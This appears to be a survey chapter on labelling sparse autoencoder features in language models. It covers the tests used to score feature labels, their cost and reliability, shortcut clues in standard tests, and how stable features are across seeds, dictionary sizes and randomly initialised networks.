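In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 46% of the texts written from SAEExplainer's labels activated their features, compared with 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels, which came from the small model GPT-4o mini. Using a stronger explainer was therefore enough to get most of the improvement over the default. A likely weakness of the training method is that it rewards a label for the single strongest activation that its texts produce, so a label for the buffer feature could get the full reward without covering *Buffy*.

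*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Gemma 3 to label features, using up to 48,000 features and their Neuronpedia labels. The best explainer agreed with the existing labels for 52% to 80% of new features, depending on the test set, compared with 1% to 3% before training. The judging model counted a label as agreeing if it was broader or narrower than the existing one, or closely associated with it. Agreement was lower in later layers. The same explainer worked on a second dictionary for the layer it was trained on without further training, which avoids running a large corpus through the model again. When given two directions at once, one for river names and one for overflowing, it produced "river overflow".

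Before training, Meng and colleagues checked by hand 200 random features from one Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of 262,000. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label. These figures come from a single dictionary and the group's own judgement, but they are far worse than the successful examples in most papers would suggest. The group therefore trained and tested only on features with a consistent pattern and a specific label. As a result, the agreement figures apply to the features that are easiest to name, and the explainer can still learn mistakes that the filter missed.

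### What the explainer has words for

An explainer describes a feature with the concepts and words it already has, and some features may match none of them. Suppose a network has a feature for passages where a writer concedes a point and is about to take it back. English has no common word for this, so an explainer might well label the feature "expressions of agreement". That label would fit many of the passages, and a reader of the catalogue would have no reason to suspect that it left anything out. The prompt that Paulo and colleagues used makes such incomplete labels more likely, because it requires a label even when the explainer has found no real pattern.

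Different features can also get the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The researchers had labelled 101 of the features "plural nouns". Their notes record differences between some of these, such as one that fires in algebra and others that predict "are" or "were", but these details don't appear in the labels, which are typically about three words long.

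McCann argues that labels written by language models should overlap at least as much, but did not test this. Exact repeats may be less common, since explainers often write whole sentences. The hand-labelled collection also contains many closely related features, so a random sample from a dictionary would probably have fewer duplicate labels. Still, a person searching a catalogue for "plural nouns" needs to know that the matching features may do different things.

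Explainers trained on existing labels are likely to make the problem worse, because they learn only from features that an earlier model could name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their output-based methods rely on tokens in the model's vocabulary and may fail for features that words do not naturally express, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

Testing helps with unfamiliar patterns if the label can be as long and awkward as necessary. Han and colleagues list a label for a feature that fires on pieces of words ending in "m", most strongly on "UM" and "OM", less on "um", and less again on "AM" and "IM". No ordinary phrase describes this pattern, but the agent could build up a rule for it from its tests.

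## How the labels are scored and what the scores measure

Explainers label even features that have no pattern, so researchers need a way to tell good labels from bad ones. Usually another language model, the scorer, tries to predict the feature's behaviour from the label alone. This test has several versions, and a label can do well on one and badly on another.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

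OpenAI's 2023 test for neurons was simulation. The scorer reads the label and a passage and predicts how strongly the feature fires at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the actual strengths. If a_t is the actual strength at token t, p_t is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all the tokens in all the test passages, the score is

r = Σ(a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √(Σ(a_t − ā)² × Σ(p_t − p̄)²).

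A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the feature's activation, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Suppose a feature fires only on the third of four tokens, at strength 8. A scorer that predicts 0, 0, 5, 0 gets a 1, because the correlation ignores the scale of the predictions. Predicting 0, 5, 5, 0 gives 0.58, and predicting 0, 5, 0, 0 gives −0.33.

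A feature fires on very little text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly help to predict whether the feature fires, and only secondarily how strongly. Two of their tests therefore need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads the label and a few passages and picks the passages in which the feature fires. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the feature fires on them. Fuzzing is the test on which the buffer label covering *Buffy* scored higher than the narrower one. That label also scored higher on detection, by 93% to 74%. Guessing gives about 50% on both tests.

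A label can correctly describe the tokens a feature fires on but be too broad to identify the passages where it fires. One feature in Gemma 2 9B fires on "is" in phrases such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its label describes verbs that link a subject to further information. The label scored 90% on fuzzing, because the scorer recognized a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored 43% on detection, worse than guessing, because almost any passage contains a verb of this kind.

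The reverse problem shows up in simulation. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 97% on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the scorer only had to recognize that the marked text was part of a web address, while for simulation it had to work out which parts activated the feature.

### Tests with probabilities, embeddings and interventions

Paulo and colleagues introduced three more tests. In surprisal scoring, a language model calculates the probability of a passage when it follows the label and when it follows the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should raise the probability of passages that activate the feature, and have less effect on other passages. The score is the chance that the label raises the probability of a randomly chosen activating passage more than that of a randomly chosen non-activating one.

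Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A small model turns the label and each passage into lists of numbers, and the score measures how reliably the passages that activate the feature land closer to the label than other passages do. This works best for labels about topics. One feature that fires on "plus" had a label about logical operators and conjunctions, which scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, below the 0.5 expected by chance. A sentence about potato bread that begins with "Plus" is not similar in meaning to a description of conjunctions.

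All these tests measure whether a label predicts where a feature fires, not whether changing the feature changes what the model does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* showed in 2023 that a high score on simulation, then the standard test, did not guarantee that a neuron had much causal effect on the concept in its label.

Intervention scoring tests the effect directly. Researchers strengthen the feature while the model writes some text, and have the model write from the same prompts without the change. A scorer then reads each text and calculates how probable the label is. If z is the label, i is a text written with the change and g is one written without it, the score is

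S = average of log p(z | i) − average of log p(z | g).

A very strong intervention can make a model produce the same words whatever the prompt, which makes the effect easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that change the model's next-token predictions by the same amount. By this measure, features with poor input labels had slightly better output labels.

### What the tests cost and how well they match human judgement

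Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against about 700 passages, on a scale from 1 (the label is unrelated to the text) to 4 (the label describes which tokens activate the feature). They then calculated how closely each test's ranking of the labels matched the human ranking. The costs below assume 100 passages per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, except for embedding, which uses a much smaller model.

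| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | – | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing scores agree best with human ratings, though the rating scale may favour fuzzing because the highest rating is for labels that describe the right tokens. Running simulation at the lower price requires the scorer's probabilities for every token in the prompt, which providers of the leading commercial models do not offer.

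Checking a million labels by detection would cost about $5,900, which is about 30 times the group's figure of $200 for writing them and about 13 times the more realistic figure of $440. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, it would cost about $55,000. Cost is probably one reason many public entries have no score.

The tests also agree only partly. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and only 0.44 between simulation and detection. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test where possible. Fuzzing and detection are a sensible pair because fuzzing checks the tokens and detection checks the passages.

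### A high score on a rare feature

Detection and fuzzing tests usually contain about as many positive cases as negative ones, but most features are rare in ordinary text. Suppose a scorer using a label accepts 90% of the passages in which a feature fires and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, is (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925, which looks excellent.

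If the feature fires in one passage out of 10,000, a million passages contain 100 in which it fires. The scorer accepts 90 of these, along with 5% of the other 999,900, or 49,995. The feature fires in fewer than 0.2% of the 50,085 passages the scorer accepts. Paulo and colleagues say that activating passages are rarer than one in 10,000 for each feature.

The share of the scorer's picks that are right depends heavily on how common the feature is. The "Golden" feature fires on about one token in 1,900, so it could appear in as many as one in 60 passages of 32 tokens. At the same error rates, about 24% of the scorer's picks would then be right.

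A test with 100 non-activating passages is too small to find the errors that matter for a rare feature. For half of the scorer's picks in the first example to be right, it could wrongly accept only about one in 11,000 non-activating passages. Even if it made no mistakes on 100 such passages, its true error rate could easily be 1% or 2%. A score of 0.925 is still useful for comparing two labels for the same feature, but it does not mean that a search of a large text collection with that label would return mostly passages that activate the feature.

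Random passages are also easy to reject. If a feature fires on "bank" only when the word refers to money, a random sample may contain no passages about riverbanks, and the label "the word bank" will pass. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder counterexamples from passages that activate features with similar directions. They cite other work in which many labels could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

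A test that uses only the strongest activating passages has a similar weakness, because it will miss a label's failures on weaker ones.

### Features that miss cases their labels cover

A label may also be broader than the feature it describes. Suppose that every passage that activates a feature is a harmful request, but the feature doesn't activate on half of all harmful requests. The label "harmful requests" will probably still score well on detection, because a random sample of non-activating text contains few harmful requests.

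In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fire on new text that resembles their known examples. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write 10 similar ones, and recorded how many of these activated the feature. They left the label out of the prompt so that a bad label could not affect the result. In early trials, adding the label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

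The test used features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. People who did not know where the texts came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from that feature's own examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of genuine examples, so poor imitation does not explain most of the failures.

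Only about 6% of the well-labelled features had this problem, but the group had first removed rare features and those that stopped firing when their examples were shortened. Just over 20% of the original sample remained, and these features were probably simpler than average. Larger dictionaries also had lower sensitivity on average.

### Whether the same feature gets the same score twice

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) tested how much scores depend on choices unrelated to the feature. The study used dictionaries for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in most experiments. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, it measured purity, which is high when the passages that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that contain the concept in its label.

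They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the source of the passages (general web text from two collections, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of 10 example passages from a feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label, using three paraphrases with the same meaning

They also scored three kinds of sparse autoencoder while keeping everything else the same, and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each factor. For simulation, the random draw accounted for about half and the text source for nearly 40%, while the kind of autoencoder accounted for 2% or 3%. For detection, the text source accounted for 60% on Pythia and 46% on Apertus, and the kind of autoencoder for 1% and 15%. The choices in the procedure together outweighed the kind of autoencoder on every test. If two papers use different procedures,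 a difference between their scores may therefore be weak evidence of which dictionary is better.

The group also calculated a reliability coefficient for each test,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

Within-feature variance is how much a feature's score changes when the procedure changes. A coefficient near 1 means features keep their scores, and one below 0.5 counts as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same feature differ at least as much as scores for different features. Each cell lists the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

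| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text source | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label had little effect on its simulation and detection scores, but a new random draw changed both a lot. One Pythia feature received the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", on three draws, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01.

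The lists of best features changed too. When van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten features with the highest simulation scores on two different draws, the lists overlapped no more than chance would produce, which with 239 features is fewer than one shared feature on average. For detection scores, the overlap was at chance on Apertus and about twice chance on Pythia. For fuzzing scores, it was four to six times chance, but that is still only two or three shared features out of ten. Someone who selects the "most interpretable" features from a single run for closer study may be choosing them largely by luck.

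Some of the variation between text sources is real. One Pythia feature got a label about bacteria and infection from general web text and a label about computer viruses from code, and both scored well on simulation. The feature apparently covers both kinds of infection, and each source showed only one. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore caution against treating every difference between corpora as an error. But scores also differed between the two collections of general web text, where specialization is a much less likely explanation.

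The variation between draws may be larger here than in other studies. Averaged over 239 Pythia features, simulation scores were 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another, and the five draws ranked in the same order on Apertus. If the draws had been independent for each feature, averages over so many features would have differed by only a few hundredths, so something common to all features within a draw probably affected the scores. The group also prompted the simulator for one number per passage, not one per token as in OpenAI's version. For detection, the group used only 10 activating and 10 non-activating passages per feature. If the scorer's true accuracy is 75%, a test of 20 passages has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a test of 200. Many public scores come from tests about as small as the group's.

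Average scores over many labels are much more stable than scores for individual labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. One SAEBench measure is the average score of labels for randomly selected features. In five runs on the same dictionary with different random seeds, this average was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Scores for individual features could still be unstable, because random errors largely cancel in an average.

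A stable average can still be uninformative. Chanin trained each of four variants of one kind of sparse autoencoder three times, and could not reliably tell the variants apart by their label scores because the scores varied too much by chance between training runs and between snapshots of the same run. Chanin also used artificial data with known features to check whether higher scores on some of the other measures went with better dictionaries. Label scores could not be checked this way, because the artificial features have no text for a language model to describe.

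### Scoring well without reading the label

A score is supposed to measure what the scorer learned from the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) reported that the standard tests contain clues unrelated to the label.

Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing tests for which Neuronpedia stores the individual answers, covering 500 random features of a dictionary for GPT-2 Small. Each test has 20 activating and 5 non-activating passages. Neuronpedia cuts the activating passages to 17 tokens around the point where the feature activates most strongly, so the middle token is nearly always marked. In the non-activating passages, the software marks other positions and almost never the middle one. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

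The stored tests do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software and had to infer one of its settings. If the marks in the non-activating passages were instead at random positions, the middle-token rule would score 0.880. A simpler rule that only counts the marks does not depend on that setting and scores 0.969, because non-activating passages have about twice as many marks as activating ones (3.6 on average against 1.9).

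Other tests have different clues. The current version of Paulo and colleagues' software marks the same position in every non-activating passage, and a rule that checks this position scores 0.978. In OpenAI's simulation data, the five passages that activate each neuron most strongly always come first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it could not have used this clue.

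OpenAI's data also show that simulation combines two skills, identifying the right passages and identifying the right tokens within them. Chen calculated that a predictor would score 0.288 if it knew each passage's true average activation strength and gave that number to every token. Such a predictor would outscore GPT-4 without knowing which tokens in a passage activate the neuron.

The scorers do not seem to have relied on the middle-token shortcut. For each of three language models, Chen found 16 passages where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. The models correctly accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages whose middle token was unmarked, and rejected all 5 non-activating passages whose middle token was marked, though 16 passages are too few to be certain. The models did tend to score higher on features where counting marks also works well. They may have been using the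 number of marks, or those features may be easier to recognize.

Chen then built a cleaner simulation test from ordinary web text, with the token that most strongly activates the feature at a random position in each activating passage. Jev, a commercial model, scored 0.331 across 49 features when it had the right labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among the features. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. So the labels contain information about where features fire, although high scores on the older tests are weak evidence of this.

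Jev scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages for the same 49 features. The two sets of passages also differ in length and in their share of activating examples, so the clue may not explain the whole difference. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so comparing scores from the same test is safer than comparing scores across tests. However, 49 features are too few to show that the clues never affect a ranking.

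### Bad labels and features with nothing to label

A low score can mean that the explainer missed a pattern or that the feature has none. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) describes a visual tool that helps people distinguish the two. For each of 16,384 features in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary, it shows example passages, labels from three explainers, and fuzzing, detection and embedding scores for each label.

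Three experts each spent about two hours with the tool, sorting between 85 and 106 features by hand. A classifier then extended each expert's decisions to the rest of the dictionary. Depending on the expert, 45% to 51% of the features fell in the well-explained category, and another 43% to 46% fired on mixed passages with no coherent pattern. In only 5% to 9% had the explainers missed a pattern, such as a shared piece of a word or a shared topic.

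If these proportions are roughly right, most of the failures come from the dictionary, and better explainers would fix only a small part of the catalogue. This would help explain why stronger explainers help so little, and it is consistent with the hand check by Meng and colleagues, who found no coherent pattern in most features.

The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend mainly on the classifier. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one of the researchers had categorized with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement across all categories, the experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many borderline features, and its categories are a matter of judgement. But all three experts agreed that incoherent features were the main problem.

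The group also tried sorting the features by similarity and label scores alone. This method classed 58% of the reference set's incoherent features as well explained and correctly identified only 10%. The experts' sessions identified 67% to 87%. The automatic method used the tool's default cut-offs, and stricter ones might have classed fewer incoherent features as well explained, but the experts made little use of the scores.

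Some problems can't be found by testing a single label. One expert found a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", including "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". A second feature fires on "state", and the label "references to 'state'" describes it accurately and would deserve a high score. The expert had to compare the two features to see that the dictionary had divided the words arbitrarily.

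### What a trustworthy score must report

A score of 0.84, reported alone, could come from any of these tests, under conditions that make it easy or hard to achieve. Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers always report the text source, how many example passages they used and how they selected them, the number of random draws, the exact explainer, and at least one measure of stability. Researchers should also report the scorer, since Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers give lower fuzzing and detection scores, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives higher simulation scores than Llama 3.1 70B for the same labels.

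Chen adds two comparisons on the same passages: the best score a simple rule can get without reading the label, and the score with shuffled labels. A score is evidence about the label only if it beats both. Test designers can also remove some clues by cutting passages at random positions and by marking non-activating passages in the same way as activating ones. Chen worked out mathematically that marking passages this way would make any rule based only on the marks no better than guessing, but has not yet built such a test.

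For rare features, the report should give how often the feature fires and the share of non-activating passages that the scorer wrongly accepted, so that readers can calculate how many of the passages a label picks out actually activate the feature. The non-activating passages should include near misses, and the results should make clear whether the label predicts the feature's input, its effect on the output, or both.

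Repeating a test is affordable for a sample of features but not for a whole catalogue. At the detection prices Paulo and colleagues give, five draws for each of 1,000 randomly chosen features would cost about $30, while doing the same for a million would cost about $30,000. The sample is enough to estimate the average quality of the labels and how much the scores vary, but labels outside it remain untested.

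## Whether the entries are stable, separate and complete

A label can accurately describe a feature that a slightly different training run of the autoencoder would not have produced. Researchers have checked for this by repeating the training, comparing dictionaries of different sizes and running the procedure on untrained networks. They have also looked for concepts that a network represents but that are missing from its dictionary.

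### Repeating the training with a new random seed

An autoencoder starts training with random weights set by a number called the seed. If training finds parts that the network really has, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on activations from an MLP in the small open model Pythia 160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seeds.

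The same feature can have a different index number in each dictionary, so the researchers had to pair the features up before comparing them. They measured how alike two features are by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to features X and Y in the other dictionary, and feature B has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1. Joining the closest pair first would put A with X and leave B with Y, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm puts A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65.

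Paulo and Belrose paired the features twice, once by their encoder weights and once by their directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this standard, and 30% did in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

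Some of these unmatched features have good labels. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The most similar feature in the other dictionary, with a similarity of 0.10, fires on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Features that appeared under more seeds had better label scores on average, but a high score does not show that a feature will appear under another seed.

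*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The difference from the earlier experiment may be partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the group compared only directions, not encoder weights.

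The features that keep reappearing also contribute most to the reconstructions and the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of these stable features from the reconstructions and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features fire less often. Removing the stable features did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions. Labels for stable features more often described phrases, grammatical roles or broad groups of meanings, while the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of labels for stable ones.

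Unstable features together cover much the same region of the activations in every run, so they are not simply noise. Two dictionaries can fill that region with features pointing in different directions. The group reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding into a small region is enough to make features unstable, though unstable features in real models may have other causes. Where crowding is the cause, a label describes only one of many directions the autoencoder could have used to cover the region.

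Training on more data makes features more stable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For one kind of autoencoder, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a shared feature, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. The dictionaries trained on less data already reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are stable. More data may not be enough to stabilise every feature. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even when training ran to 10 billion tokens.

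The type of autoencoder makes a larger difference. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of a ReLU autoencoder's features were stable and 0.3% were unstable. But its reconstructions explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK autoencoder with about as many active features. Someone who wants repeatable entries may therefore have to accept less accurate reconstructions.

### Splitting and absorption

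The entries also depend on the dictionary's size. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. The two dictionaries may both be correct and differ only in their level of detail, like a gazetteer that lists towns and one that lists only counties.

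Feature absorption is more troublesome because it makes an entry misleading. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a dictionary with one feature for words that start with "L" and another for the token "lion". Suppose the network represents "lion" with one direction for the initial letter and another for the animal. A faithful dictionary would activate both features on "lion". But training penalizes active features, and a "lion" feature that includes the initial-letter direction can give the same reconstruction by itself. The "starts with L" feature then no longer fires on "lion".

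The label "words that start with L" still looks right, but someone who used the feature to find all such words would miss the word "lion". Absorption may therefore be one reason why Tian and colleagues found low sensitivity in some well-labelled features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured something similar in an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single list of numbers. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature fired on most inputs with the prefix "a". In a dictionary of 2,048, the best match for "a" had lost many of them to narrower features:

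| Prefix | Share that activates the "a" feature, 512-feature dictionary | Share that activates the "a" feature, 2,048-feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| ah | 100% | 100% |
| ab | 96% | 24% |
| ap | 88% | 34% |
| as | 99% | 39% |

The larger dictionary had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", which fired on 78% to 89% of inputs with those prefixes. A general feature for "a" returned in still larger dictionaries. The dip also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per input as the largest ones. At least in this case, the dictionary lost the general feature because its limit on active features was too strict.

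### Whether one size is the right one

If splitting reached a natural end, the largest dictionary would hold the network's basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones).

Researchers tested completeness by moving features from a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features into one with 768. If a feature only repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained, adding it usually made the reconstruction worse, because the same information was counted twice. But 657 features had no close match, and adding features like these tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information altogether. One of the 657 fires on "make sure", and its closest match in the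 smaller dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3.

To test whether features can be broken into smaller parts, the group trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 units, on the directions of the 49,152 features in a larger dictionary. It described each direction with about four units. The feature for Albert Einstein combined units for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital "E". When a language model used the labels of a feature's units to pick the feature from five candidates, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the units captured only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something that none of them covers.

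Leask and colleagues explain these mixtures with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine, although colour and shape are the simpler units. A small dictionary can miss features and a large one can merge them, and the group concluded that no single size is likely to be right for every purpose.

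Peng and colleagues disagree. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, that the directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and that their strengths vary freely in every combination. They then prove that no dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active features at a time, and that any dictionary with fewer than M features needs at least 2K for some activations, so the original set is the only efficient one in this sense.

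In the coloured-shapes example, the nine features need only one active feature where the six simpler ones need two, which seems to contradict the proof. This works because each colour and shape is either present or absent. If blue and square both have strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). A square that is twice as blue gives (2, 1), which is not a multiple of (1, 1), so a single "blue square" feature cannot reproduce both. Whether sparsity favours simple units or mixtures therefore depends partly on how much the strengths vary in real networks, which neither result shows.

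Peng and colleagues also work out what a dictionary too small to hold everything should contain. If p_i is the share of inputs in which direction i is present, a dictionary of m features should recover that direction whenever

p_i ≥ C T(m),

where T(m) is the sum of these shares for all directions after the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary leaves out less, so T(m) shrinks and rarer directions qualify. The common ones should remain.

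The researchers tested this on two embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, was much less consistent, with a median overlap of 1%.

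These results don't conflict with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries are less consistent from seed to seed. Larger dictionaries add rarer features, and if those change most, the common features can stay the same while the overall share of matches falls. The theory still needs testing on the internal layers of ordinary language models, where most catalogues come from. About 30% of the features in the smaller dictionaries lacked a match in at least one comparison, and whether they would become stable at larger sizes is unknown.

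Experiments with images give another reason to be careful about size. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with labels that people had given to photographs. They then edited the photographs to change one thing at a time, such as making a bird's plain breast spotted. A feature that really detects spots should start firing when the spots appear. The group scored each dictionary as

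Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average change in the matched features when an attribute is added, and Δ_rem is the same for an attribute that is taken away.

With TopK autoencoders and bird photographs, agreement with the human labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the features' response to edited images peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On photographs of everyday scenes, the response to edits eventually declined as the dictionary grew for three of the four types of autoencoder. A likely reason is that a larger dictionary has more features that occur alongside an attribute without depending on it. For example, a feature for a type of twig could match the label "spotted breast" if spotted birds often sit on such twigs, but editing the bird would not change the feature. The dictionaries in this study had only 128 to 4,096 features, so the best sizes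 it found do not apply to language models.

### Mixed and duplicate features

Features within a single dictionary can also overlap or mix several things. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 autoencoders and over 28,000 of their features, with special attention to the ones that matter most. They define a feature's dominance on a token as its share of the total strength of all features,

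ρ_i = z_i / Σ z_j,

and average this over many tokens. In the typical dictionary, the ten features that fire most often made up 7.8% of the total strength on a token, although the dictionaries contained thousands of features.

For each feature, a language model used the label to rank three passages by how strongly the feature would fire on them. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and for two types of autoencoder it was absent or slightly reversed. The overall gap is still surprising, because researchers are most likely to rely on the features that contribute most to a reconstruction, and one would hope those were the clearest.

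The most dominant features differed more in how often they were duplicated. They had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature, counting pairs whose directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. Zhang and Wang describe a pattern they call sharding, in which two features have nearly the same direction but fire in different places. In a dictionary for Pythia 160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". One of the two fired 316 times and the other 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. When the researchers added each feature's direction while the model processed the same prompts, both raised the probability of "aim" as the next word by similar amounts.

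These two features could both have accurate labels, but the labels would not show that the features have much the same effect. A researcher looking for the cause of an output would see two minor causes in different texts rather than one important one. Searching a dictionary for similar directions takes little compute, so a catalogue could list each feature's near-duplicates.

### Random networks and random directions

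A more basic worry is that autoencoders and explainers might produce convincing entries for any network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, which erased everything the models had learned in training. They then trained TopK autoencoders on these randomized models and had Llama 3.1 70B write and test labels for 100 features from each.

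In many cases, especially for the larger models, the fuzzing scores for random networks were close to those for trained networks. When the researchers ran a control that replaced each token with fresh random noise every time it occurred, scores fell to about the level of guessing. A random network can score higher because it still turns the word "river" into much the same activation each time. An autoencoder can find a feature for "river", and an explainer can label it correctly, but the feature reflects only the input text and nothing the network has learned.

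The features themselves did differ between trained and random networks. In trained networks, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract things, while features of random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average label score cannot show that a dictionary contains something learned, not that dictionaries of trained networks contain nothing learned.

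Stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that reappeared across seeds fell sharply, although the labels could still score well. The editing test for images passed a similar check, since its score dropped to nearly zero for an untrained autoencoder.

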